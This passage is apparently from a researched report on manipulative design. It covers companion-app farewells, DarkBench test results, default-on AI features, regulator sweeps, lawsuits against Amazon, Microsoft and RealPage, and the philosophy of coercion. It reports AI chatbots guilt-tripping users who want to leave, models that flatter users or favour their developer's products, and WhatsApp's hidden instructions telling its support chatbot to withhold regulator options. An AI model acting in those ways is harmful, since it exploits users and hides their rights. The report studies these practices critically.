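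### Companion apps that respond to a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters. Users sometimes say goodbye before leaving, so the software can detect that they are about to go and reply before they do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 11.5% of conversations with the wellness app Flourish and 23.2% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

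To audit six popular companion apps, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. After it had exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each one used emotional manipulation.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did so (an earlier draft gave 43%). The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish produced no such replies, though with 200 tests its true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. If users of the other five apps said goodbye as often as users of Flourish and Cleverbot, and received the same replies that GPT-4o received, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would include such a reply.

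The audit recorded what the apps said but did not establish why they said it. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference between Flourish and the other apps to design aims, since Flourish is a public benefit corporation focused on mental health, but one app is too few to establish that. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and users write many of the characters on Character.ai. A possessive reply may therefore come from the personality somebody gave the character, rather than from a company's plan to keep people talking.

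An audit also can't show whether such replies work, and chat logs can't easily show it either. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Conversations tended to last much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. The messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to send and receive them.

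De Freitas and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the replies at random. In their main experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an invented app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

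| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
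| Pressure to answer a question | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness: "I exist solely for you" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The hook kept them longest, without significantly increasing their intention to quit. The more common "You're leaving already?" also had no significant effect on this intention, while restraint, neediness and pressure all raised it. A company that looked only at time spent and cancellations might therefore remove the aggressive replies and keep the hook.

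The researchers' statistical analysis linked the hook's effect to curiosity, not enjoyment. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after every manipulative reply, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because they wrote short complaints and left. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after such a reply, about three-quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, including one who offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". If these messages were counted as engagement, they would look like interest in the app, although many came from people trying to leave it.

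Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hook worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation, so it does not seem to depend on a long acquaintance. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary of the research for a webinar, reports that people who perceived an intention to manipulate them were less likely to continue out of curiosity, so recognising the hook may weaken it.

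These experiments show that the replies can delay an exit by about 30 to 90 seconds, but not how they affect regular users. The participants said goodbye on instruction from the software, and had used the chatbot for at most 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to a companion every evening for a year may feel more guilt, or may have learned to ignore these replies. The intention to quit is also hypothetical, and people who enjoy an app in other ways may put up with a reply they dislike. Measuring lasting effects would require varying an app's farewells at random for several weeks and tracking how often people returned, how long they stayed and whether they were glad they had.

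### DarkBench

The farewell audit tested real apps with an ordinary goodbye. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead tested language models directly, using 660 prompts in six categories designed to provoke manipulative or harmful answers. Three of the tested models also judged all the answers.

| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
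| User retention | Trying to create a sense of friendship with the user | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing misinformation, criminal advice or similar content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring its developer's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Dishonestly reinforcing the user's views | 13% |

Across all 14 models, 48% of answers contained the pattern that the prompt was meant to bring out. This figure doesn't measure how often ordinary chatbot answers are manipulative. Estimating that would require a random sample of everyday prompts, because a user who says they are lonely and want a friend is much more likely to get a friendly answer than one who asks how to boil an egg.

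Some categories are also more closely related to steering than others. Changing the meaning of a summary may just be a mistake, and a model that gives criminal advice may be doing what the user wants. User retention and brand bias are more relevant because they could benefit the company at the user's expense. Brand bias ranged from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4, and user retention from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

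Models from the same company tended to have similar overall scores. Kran and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the companies' values and safety policies, but shared training data could produce the same pattern. They also write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but the test records only the models' answers, so it cannot show what the designers intended. A model might praise its own developer because the company trained it to, or because its training data included a lot of the company's publicity.

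Using language models as judges also introduces error. The Gemini judge rated Gemini models more leniently on brand bias than the other two judges did. The researchers used three judges for this reason, and human experts in dark patterns reviewed the samples.

The results are most useful for comparing models under the same pressure, but companies have since replaced all 14 models. Kran and colleagues also tested the models without the hidden instructions that companies add to their chatbots. Those instructions could make a chatbot more or less manipulative than its underlying model. In the bookshop experiment, such instructions changed people's choices far more than the product's position did. A current audit would have to test the finished products, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and repeat the tests after each update.

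### AI features that are on by default

Some steering happens through the menus and buttons around a model. In several of the 90 examples collected by Beignon and colleagues, a company gave an AI feature the space or function of something people already used. WhatsApp's search bar, previously used to find contacts and messages, also began sending queries to Meta's AI assistant. On Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, a long press on the power button can open Google's Gemini. Someone looking for an old message or trying to switch off the phone could start an AI feature by accident, and the company might then count this as use.

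Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered the same AI assistant in both side toolbars, in the menu bar, in a pop-up tip and whenever the user selected text. Ignoring one button takes no effort, but users keep seeing the others. Settings that protect users were much less prominent. On X, users had to go through five steps to stop the company from training its AI on their personal data.

To find out how common such features are, auditors would install each app on a list of popular ones with a new account and check whether its AI features were on. They would count the steps needed to turn each feature off and test whether it came back after an update. Even a thorough audit would not show how many people wanted the feature. For that, researchers would need usage records from people who knew how to switch it off and could do so easily.

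### What regulators find when they check many sites

Regulators have run larger checks, called sweeps, of ordinary websites and apps. In early 2024, consumer authorities from 26 countries, working through the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network, examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. They found at least one possible dark pattern on 75.7% and two or more on 66.8%. The network did not decide whether any of these designs broke the law.

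The figure was lower, at 37%, in a sweep that the European Commission published in January 2023. National authorities checked 399 online shops for only three practices: fake countdown timers, hidden information, and designs that pushed customers towards particular purchases or subscriptions. They found at least one in 148 shops.

Academic checks differ even more. In a 2019 study, Mathur and colleagues used software to search the text of about 11,000 shopping sites and found dark patterns on roughly 11%. In another study, which Kran and colleagues cite, researchers found at least one dark pattern in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps, with an average of more than seven per app. The software could miss designs that depend on colour or layout, while people examining an app can also notice small annoyances. The percentages therefore depend as much on the definition and the method as on how companies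 behave. A rise from one sweep to the next would be informative only if the authorities had used the same checklist on similar sites.

Such totals also give a preselected newsletter box the same weight as a subscription that customers can hardly cancel. Combining the totals with experimental results would give a better idea of the likely harm. In the experiments on cookie banners, for example, hiding the refusal option behind extra clicks had a much larger effect than the other manipulative designs, so a sweep could record hidden refusal options separately and give them priority.

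Chatbots are harder to audit than web pages because their answers vary with the user, the conversation and chance. If a chatbot used an emotional hook in 1% of goodbyes, an inspector who tested 200 goodbyes would still have about a 13% chance of finding none. Tests with new accounts would also miss behaviour that appears only after the chatbot has learned about a user. Companies can avoid these problems because they can link what each user saw to what the user did next, and their A/B tests assign users to different versions at random. Outsiders may see those records only when a court or a regulator obtains them.

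## What lawsuits and company documents show

When a government agency sues a company in an American court, the company usually has to hand over relevant emails, memos and the results of its design tests. Some of these appear in public court papers, often with the most sensitive figures blacked out.

Court papers differ in how much they prove. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose the quotations that most help their case. A settlement usually ends the case before a judge or jury decides whether the allegations are true, and companies often settle without admitting wrongdoing. A finding by a judge or jury is stronger evidence, but few of these cases get that far.

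### Signing up for Amazon Prime

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and streaming. Prime then cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) describes the sign-up screens one by one.

In May 2018, shoppers without Amazon Prime saw a page they could not skip on the way to the checkout. A large orange button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a free 30-day trial of Prime, even if the customer then bought nothing, and the trial became a paid subscription unless the customer cancelled. To decline, shoppers had to click a less prominent blue link reading "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The monthly price was in small print at the bottom of the page.

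In another version, Amazon preselected free same-day delivery with a trial of Prime on the page for choosing a delivery speed. The page did not mention the price or the automatic renewal, though people could still decline Prime on a later page. People who wanted only Prime Video, a cheaper streaming service, got the full Prime subscription unless they noticed a "Change" button and switched plans.

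On phones, a panel with the Prime sign-up button covered the lower half of the screen. People had to scroll or tap a small arrow to read the full terms, including the automatic renewal. In the 2022 version, someone who had joined by mistake could not remove Prime on the final page or go back and decline it.

The complaint includes screenshots, so the layout is easy to check. The FTC relies mainly on Amazon's own documents to show that the layout misled people. According to the FTC, one document used the word "misdirection" for the contrast between the prominent button and the small link. A company newsletter said that "the issue of accidental Prime-sign ups is well documented". Amazon also surveyed people who cancelled in the winter of 2018–19, and some said they had never meant to join. In September 2020, it estimated how many subscribers did not know they had Prime. The public version of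 the complaint omits both the survey figure and the estimate.

The complaint also alleges that a senior executive told staff in June 2019 not to tackle accidental sign-ups unless they could keep subscriber numbers up. In December 2020, executives allegedly reversed changes that would have helped prevent such sign-ups. One memo rejected "clarifying" the sign-up screens, warning that Amazon's results would suffer a "shock".

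If the quotation is fair, Amazon expected to lose many subscribers if it made its screens clearer. This suggests that the company knew the wording mattered. It doesn't show how many people the old screens had misled, since a prominent price might also put off people who would have tried Prime and liked it. One of the employees who objected wrote to a vice-president in July 2020 that an unknown $12.99 charge "could mean grocery money for a family".

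### Cancelling Prime through Iliad

Amazon launched its online cancellation process in 2016 and called it Iliad, which the FTC takes as a reference to Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. Until about April 2023, American members had to use Iliad or contact customer service. On a computer, the shortest route from Amazon's home page took six clicks:

1. Open the account menu and choose "Prime Membership", the eleventh option in the third column.
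2. Click "Manage Membership".
3. Click "End Membership", which did not end the membership but opened Iliad.
4. On a page about the benefits of Prime, click "Continue to Cancel" rather than "Remind Me Later" or "Keep My Benefits".
5. On a page offering other payment plans and discounts, click "Continue to Cancel" again.
6. On a page with five options, click the last one, "End Now".

Joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling on a phone took at least eight clicks across eight pages. Several links along the way, such as an invitation to start watching videos, took people out of the cancellation process, called Iliad, before they had cancelled.

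As the complaint emphasises, only one of the five options on the last page cancelled Prime immediately. Two others also let people stop paying. "End on [date]" stopped the subscription at the end of the billing period, without a refund, and another option paused the membership and its charges until the member resumed with one click.

The FTC alleges that Amazon required customer service agents to send callers to Iliad, although the agents could cancel memberships themselves. Iliad also limited refunds to one monthly charge, so someone who had paid for several months without noticing could get more back only by persuading an agent.

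According to the FTC, Amazon judged Iliad by the number of cancellations it prevented. The complaint gives the share of people who entered Iliad in 2020 and did not cancel, and the share of that group that then used no Prime services for 30 days, but both numbers are redacted in the public version. The second would be especially useful, because someone who starts to cancel, gives up and then uses nothing for a month was probably not persuaded to stay by a reminder of the benefits.

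There is one public figure for Iliad's effect. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* mentions internal documents that the news site Insider obtained in March 2022. Insider reported that cancellations had fallen by 14% at one point in 2017, after Iliad launched. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed, and some members may have been glad to find a cheaper plan. If Iliad caused the whole drop, about one in seven people who would otherwise have cancelled stayed.

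### What the Amazon settlement decided

The only important ruling on Amazon's conduct came just before the trial. On 17 September 2025, the judge partly granted the FTC's request for a decision without a jury, according to the agency's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025). He found that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' payment details before telling them the terms of Prime. He also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

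The trial began on 22 September and the two sides settled on its fourth day, so the jury never decided whether the screens had tricked people or whether Iliad was unlawfully complicated. Amazon said that the company and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*).

Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million people who, according to the FTC, had joined Prime unintentionally or had trouble cancelling. The refunds average about $43 each, or roughly three months of Prime. The full $2.5 billion is about a tenth of the $25 billion a year that Amazon earned from Prime fees, according to the complaint. The FTC's estimate of 35 million, made for the settlement, does not separate accidental sign-ups from delayed cancellations, so it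 does not show which design did more harm.

The settlement also requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, which can no longer be labelled "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Two executives who were still defendants paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years.

### A cheaper Microsoft plan behind the cancel button

In an Australian case against Microsoft, the regulator alleges that people had to start cancelling to find the option of keeping the plan they already had, whereas Amazon's members could see that they were cancelling Prime.

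From 31 October 2024, Microsoft told Australian subscribers to Microsoft 365, which includes Word and Excel, that their plans would include its AI assistant, Copilot, and cost more. The yearly price rose from 109 to 159 Australian dollars for the Personal plan and from 139 to 179 for the Family plan, according to Capital Brief's *ACCC takes Microsoft to court for misleading 2.7m Microsoft 365 subscribers*. Subscribers with automatic renewal apparently had to either pay the higher price or cancel.

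Subscribers had a third choice, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) alleges that Microsoft left this plan out of its messages. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, subscribers could find the plan only by opening their account settings, selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. The regulator says Microsoft hid the plan deliberately to keep more people on the more expensive one.

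The plan without Copilot was harder to find than the few clicks it took would suggest, because subscribers had to click a cancel button to see it. They had no reason to do that unless they were prepared to lose Word and Excel. The ACCC argues that many people depend on these programs and have few substitutes. Someone who wanted to keep Word but not Copilot was therefore unlikely to look there.

The case concerns about 2.7 million subscribers. If all of them had paid the increase for a year, Microsoft would have earned between 108 and 135 million Australian dollars more, depending on the mix of plans. Some would have chosen Copilot anyway, so the gain from hiding the Classic plan must be smaller. Anyone with access to Microsoft's records could estimate that gain by comparing people who saw all three choices with people who saw two.

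In November 2025, Microsoft apologised to subscribers, acknowledged that it could have been clearer about the Classic plan and offered refunds to people who switched to it. The apology was not an admission of the alleged intention to hide the plan. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. The maximum fine is 50 million Australian dollars for each breach or three times the benefit from it, according to Information Age's *Microsoft 365 price hikes misled Australians, ACCC says*.

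### Why landlords accepted RealPage's rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Its users are businesses rather than consumers, but its case deals more directly than the others with the effort of overriding a computer's recommendation.

In a 2024 lawsuit, the US Justice Department alleged that RealPage used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents, and made the recommendations easier to accept than to reject. The company encouraged landlords to use an "auto-accept" setting, which put recommended rents into effect without anyone approving each one. Staff who wanted to reject a recommendation had to justify their decision. RealPage has maintained that landlords were always free to set their own rents.

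Auto-accept turns a suggestion into a default. Having to give a reason makes refusing more work and may also make it uncomfortable. An employee who rejects the recommended rent has put their own judgment on record and can't blame the software if the flat stays empty.

RealPage and the department proposed a settlement in November 2025. According to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*, it changes several of these features:

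- Auto-accept may work only within limits that the user has set.
- RealPage may not require users to accept its recommended rents.
- The software's limits on price changes must treat increases and decreases equally.

The last rule matters because unequal limits can push prices up even when individual recommendations look reasonable. Suppose the software recommends five increases and five decreases of 3% each for a flat that rents for $2,000. If the landlord accepts them all, the rent ends at about $1,991. If the increases take effect automatically and the decreases need an approval that nobody gives, it ends at about $2,319. This example is invented, and real recommendations would respond to the current rent. A shopping agent that reordered products automatically but asked permission before switching to a cheaper brand could have the same bias towards higher prices.

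The settlement also stops RealPage's software from using competitors' sensitive information to set rents, according to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). A court-appointed monitor would check compliance. RealPage pays no penalty and admits no wrongdoing, as LegalTech Monitor's *DOJ Settles Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims With Landlord Tech Company RealPage* (2025) reported. The settlement needs the court's approval. In May 2026, the department answered eight public comments and said it would ask the court to enter the judgment, according to Learn Laws' *DOJ Stands Firm on RealPage Antitrust Settlement Amidst Public Scrutiny* (2026).

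The case does not clearly show how much the effort of rejecting a recommended rent influences landlords, because they may also accept a high rent for the money. When a landlord's employee gives up on rejecting a rent, the tenant pays more and never sees the recommendation, whereas a Prime customer who gives up on cancelling loses their own money.

### TikTok's scrolling and time limits

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's "addictive design" breaks the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, which make it very easy to keep using the app. The Commission says the constant flow of new content puts users' brains into "autopilot mode" (Tamsut, 2026, *EU says TikTok's 'addictive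 design' harms children*).

TikTok offers tools for limiting screen time, but the Commission considers them weak because users can easily dismiss them and they "introduce limited friction", according to Spotmedia's *The European Commission urges TikTok to abandon infinite scrolling*. The Commission also says that parental controls may not work well because parents need time and skill to set them up.

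The Commission wants TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommendation system. This remedy would add friction, whereas the Amazon settlement removes it. A reasonable objection is that a break users cannot easily dismiss also overrides a choice. The force of this objection depends on whether people dismiss the reminder because they want to keep watching or out of habit. Counting dismissals would not distinguish the two, but asking users the next day whether they wished they had stopped could help.

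TikTok has called the provisional findings on its addictive design under the Digital Services Act "categorically false" and said it will challenge them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). The findings follow an investigation that began in February 2024. TikTok has the right to see the evidence and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

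The Commission's published summary gives no estimate of how much each feature increases viewing. The Netflix autoplay experiment may not apply to an app with short videos and a younger audience. TikTok could measure each feature's effect by switching off one feature at a time for random groups of users. If it has already done so, the results would be more informative than anything either side has said in public.

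### Hidden instructions for WhatsApp's help chatbot

Some company documents become public without a lawsuit. In October 2026, WIRED reported that WhatsApp's help pages contained hidden instructions for a chatbot. Redact, which sells software for deleting personal data, had found them in the pages' code.

Saltman (2026), the founder of Redact, explains in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that Redact read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them. Most were harmless, such as notes that cleared up confusing terms. One told the chatbot never to suggest that a user enter a false age.

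Two instructions were more troubling. People can delete a WhatsApp account only in the app on their main phone, so someone who has lost the phone or the number has to wait for WhatsApp to delete the inactive account automatically. This generally takes 120 days, or 365 in the United States. In the hidden text, the chatbot was told to explain the waiting periods, with the instruction: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It was also told not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually, or that the user could try another phone with an active number.

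Under the other instruction, the chatbot was not to cite privacy laws after a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court, even if the user had raised those laws. Yet WhatsApp tells users in its own European privacy policy that they have the right to complain to a data protection authority (The Hacker News, *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages*, 2026).

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, confirmed to WIRED that the text was meant for its support chatbot and said that a bug had put it in the pages. A spokesperson said the company wants its support chatbots "not to offer legal advice". That is sensible, since a chatbot could easily get the law wrong, but telling someone that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice. The first instruction also applied even if the user had not mentioned the law.

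Redact has a commercial interest in the subject, because people who struggle to delete their data are potential customers. But outsiders can check its main claim, because the Internet Archive saved a copy of the account deletion page that includes the hidden text. WhatsApp removed all 102 blocks between 15 and 18 October, according to *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026).

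Redact read the chatbot's instructions but did not test its answers, so nobody outside the company knows whether the chatbot followed them. Nor has anyone shown that a user failed to complain as a result. Still, the episode shows how a chatbot could steer people by leaving out options. A user who hears only about the waiting period may conclude that there is nothing else to do, and the answer would not reveal that the company had ruled out the alternatives in advance. In the bookshop experiment, too, changing a chatbot's hidden instructions had a large effect on people's choices, and few of them noticed.

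### Which designs end up in court

These five cases are not a representative sample of consumer technology. Regulators have few lawyers and many possible targets, so they tend to pick cases with large companies, serious complaints and strong evidence. In the 2024 international sweep, authorities found possible dark patterns on most of the subscription websites and apps they checked, but hardly any of the companies behind them will ever have to show a court their internal memos.

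The strength of the evidence also depends on what employees write down. According to the FTC, when an Amazon programme manager raised a problem with Prime in an email to many colleagues, a vice-president replied that "it's not appropriate to have this conversation over email". A company with identical screens but more cautious staff would leave a much weaker record. Conversely, a company that studies its customers' mistakes to fix them can produce damaging documents that a careless competitor would never write.

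Court records also arrive late. The FTC first formally demanded information about Prime in March 2021, and the case ended four and a half years later. Amazon replaced several of the disputed screens in the meantime, so the complaint partly describes designs that customers no longer see. Chatbots change even faster. WhatsApp's hidden instructions disappeared within ten days of their discovery.

Companies in general may not behave as badly as the worst email in a complaint suggests, and a company without such emails may still treat its users badly. Judging how companies treat their users mostly requires ordinary figures, such as the share of people who start to cancel and then give up. Amazon's figures are still redacted.

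## Where ethics and law draw the line between a nudge and coercion

Amazon Prime members who start to cancel and then give up may do so for different reasons. Some may decide to stay after reading about the benefits, some may misread a button, and others may run out of patience. Philosophers treat these as different kinds of influence, and the law permits some and prohibits others. Even if Amazon published the share of members who gave up, we could not tell from that figure alone whether the company had wronged them.

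### Coercion as a threat or a loss of options

In his essay *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that coercion involves a threat. In simplified form, A coerces B into not doing something if A threatens to make doing it much worse for B in order to stop B, and B holds back at least partly because of the threat. A robber with a gun coerces the victim, but a shop that offers a discount does not coerce its customers, because those who turn it down are no worse off than before.

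Nozick counts a proposal as a threat if it would leave the person worse off than in the normal and expected course of events. But "expected" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does him a favour. The proposal is an offer compared with a usual day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave.

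The same ambiguity makes the theory hard to apply to consumer platforms. People who dislike advertisements became worse off when OpenAI added them to ChatGPT's free plan in 2026. Yet it would be odd to call this coercion, because nobody had a right to a free chatbot without advertisements. Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book, also called *Coercion*, handles such cases by comparing a proposal with what people have a right to, rather than with what they are used to. Critics reply that this is circular if the point of calling something coercive is to explain why it is wrong. The problem is smaller in consumer disputes, because a contract or a law often settles the customer's rights, such as the right to cancel a subscription.

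In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that people need an adequate range of options to run their own lives. He described a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her. She makes choices all day, but every one has to serve her survival. On this view, coercion is wrong largely because it deliberately takes acceptable options away.

People can also lack options without anyone coercing them. If a town has only one doctor, patients have no alternative, but the doctor has not coerced them by being there. Raz's account allows for this, because under it coercion requires a person who deliberately worsens someone else's choices. A platform is therefore not coercive just because people cannot do without it, but its owner has the means to coerce them.

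### Three accounts of manipulation

Raz also pointed out that manipulation distorts how a person chooses among their options without changing them. Philosophers disagree about what the distortion consists of.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence. A manipulator covertly exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, such as impatience or loneliness, whereas victims of coercion know what is happening to them. Online services are well suited to manipulation, in the three writers' view, because companies can learn each user's weaknesses and act on them through screens that people have stopped noticing.

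Much manipulation is visible, however. When a companion app answers a goodbye with "I exist solely for you", few users will miss the appeal to guilt. Those who define manipulation as hidden influence can answer that the purpose is still hidden, because a user may not realise that the company benefits from longer conversations. That answer covers some cases, but not that of a user who recognises the guilt trip, knows why the company uses it, and stays anyway because leaving feels unkind.

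Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) argues that beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards. A belief should fit the evidence, for example, and guilt should fit a real wrong. On his account, a manipulator tries to move someone away from what the manipulator regards as the right belief, desire or feeling. A guilt trip is therefore manipulative if the person behind it thinks there is nothing to feel guilty about, even if the victim sees through it. An honest warning that frightens people is not manipulative, because the fear fits the danger.

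Noggle's definition is hard to apply to AI systems because it depends on what the manipulator believes, and a ranking algorithm has no beliefs about what its users ought to feel. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, programs came to change their users without anyone intending it. One reply is to look at the people who choose what the system maximises and which version to keep. If they know that a screen works because customers misread it, and keep it for that reason, they are using the mistake for their own purposes.

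Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) that influence is manipulative if the influencer aims for an effect without caring whether the method helps people see what reasons they have. A company that trained its suggestion system only on whether users accepted the suggestions would fit this description, even if nobody there wanted to mislead anyone. Much ordinary advertising would fit it too, which makes the definition less useful for deciding what to ban.

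Cass Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) defines influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. The obvious objections are that this covers nearly everything in a shop, including the music and the attractive book covers, and that it leaves open how much engagement is sufficient. Sunstein accepts that manipulation comes in degrees and that mild forms can be harmless or justified. For instance, someone who asks an app to nag them into exercising has reflected in advance and may be grateful for the nagging.

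### What follows if some default is unavoidable

Defenders of nudging often argue that nobody can present options without influencing the choice. A cafeteria has to put some food first, and a video service has to do something when an episode ends and the viewer does nothing. Thaler and Sunstein concluded that it makes no sense to object to defaults as such.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that there is a moral difference between an arrangement that happens to influence people and one designed to exploit their weaknesses. Designers can also ask people to choose for themselves, as one American pension plan did when it gave new employees 30 days to decide. Sunstein answers that requiring a choice is also a design, and that it burdens people who would rather not decide.

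The unavoidability argument shows only that a company must have some default, not that the one it picks is justified. The argument is much weaker for suggestions, because a chatbot can end its answer without offering anything, and weaker still for asking the same question five times or putting extra pages before a cancel button. A company that does these things needs some other defence, such as evidence that its customers benefit.

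### Four questions to ask about a design

These accounts suggest four questions:

1. **How costly is refusal?** The cost includes time, money, discomfort and anything else the person loses by refusing. It matters most for coercion.
2. **Can the user see the influence?** People may notice a suggestion without knowing who paid for it or how the system presents the alternatives.
3. **Whose interest does it serve?** A conflict of interest does not prove manipulation, since an honest salesperson also has one. It does mean that the company may profit from the user's mistakes and has less reason to correct them.
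4. **Can the user undo the result?** A person who can easily reverse a choice tomorrow gets a second chance to reflect on it.

The table applies them to a suggested reply, a shopping chatbot that promotes a sponsor's product, and a cancellation process with unnecessary obstacles.

| | Smart reply | Persuasive sponsored chatbot | Obstructed cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing | Typing an answer | Asking for other products or looking elsewhere | Several pages, or a phone call |
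| Visibility | The buttons are obvious, the ranking is not | The user may miss both the sponsor and the sales tactics | The obstacles are mostly obvious, but some buttons may mislead |
| Interest served | Mainly the user's | The sponsor's, and sometimes the user's too | The company's |
| Undoing it | Easy before sending, hard afterwards | Possible if the shop takes returns and the user realises what happened | The user can try again, but may not recover past payments |
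| Likely verdict | Nudge | Manipulation | Manipulation or pressure, and coercion in extreme cases |

The smart reply could still cause trouble if one tap sends it immediately. A setting that opens the reply as a draft would fix this, and the user loses little by ignoring the button.

The chatbot is harder to classify. Under the hidden-influence account, the unlabelled version in the bookshop experiment was clearly manipulative. A "Sponsored" label discloses who benefits, but not the sales tactics. Noggle's account gives a similar answer if the people instructing the chatbot know that its caveats about rival books are unfair. Sunstein's test gives a less clear answer, because the chatbot gave people reasons to think about, although one-sided ones. But nobody threatened the shoppers or prevented them from choosing another book.

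Most AI suggestions are at worst manipulative, not coercive, because a suggestion does not by itself remove the other options. Repetition makes refusing more of a burden, but usually not enough to leave people without an acceptable alternative. If an assistant made ten unwanted offers a day and each took three seconds to dismiss, the user would spend about three hours a year refusing them. That is a good reason to demand an off switch, but it is hardly coercion.

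### When friction or dependence makes refusal too costly

Pressure can become coercive if refusing keeps getting harder. Suppose a subscription is $15 a month. If cancelling takes five minutes, almost anyone who wants to leave can do so. If it takes four hours on the telephone and the customer values an hour at $20, leaving takes $80 worth of their time, which is more than five months of fees. Someone who understands this perfectly might still keep paying, so better information would not help them. The company has made it burdensome to do something they already have a right to do. Amazon's online cancellation process was far shorter than four hours, so "obstruction" describes it better than "coercion" for most customers.

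When customers depend on what they have bought on a platform, it can make refusal harder without adding a click. The FTC alleged in 2022 that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, locked the accounts of customers who disputed unauthorised charges with their card companies, cutting them off from everything they had bought. According to the FTC, Epic also warned some customers whose accounts it unlocked that it could ban them for life if they disputed another charge. Epic agreed to pay $245 million to settle the case. If the allegations are right, Epic was making a threat in Nozick's sense, since customers have a right to contest a charge they never authorised.

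Raising a price is different from coercion, even if customers depend on the product. Microsoft's Australian subscribers had no general right to keep the old price for ever. But if Microsoft hid the cheaper plan, as the regulator alleges, the effect was much the same as removing it, and subscribers felt forced to accept the higher price although the cheaper plan was still available.

AI companions and assistants could create stronger dependence, because a rival product would not have the user's history or the character they have grown attached to. Suppose a company told someone that it would erase a companion they had talked to every evening for a year unless they bought a more expensive plan. The same message to someone who installed the app yesterday would be an ordinary sales offer. Whether it coerced the long-term user would depend partly on what the company had promised and whether the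 user could take the records elsewhere.

### The thresholds in existing law

Legislators have not adopted any one philosophical theory. Their rules differ in whom they cover and in how much a regulator or claimant has to prove.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), on aggressive practices | Traders dealing with consumers | Harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs freedom of choice and is likely to change a decision |
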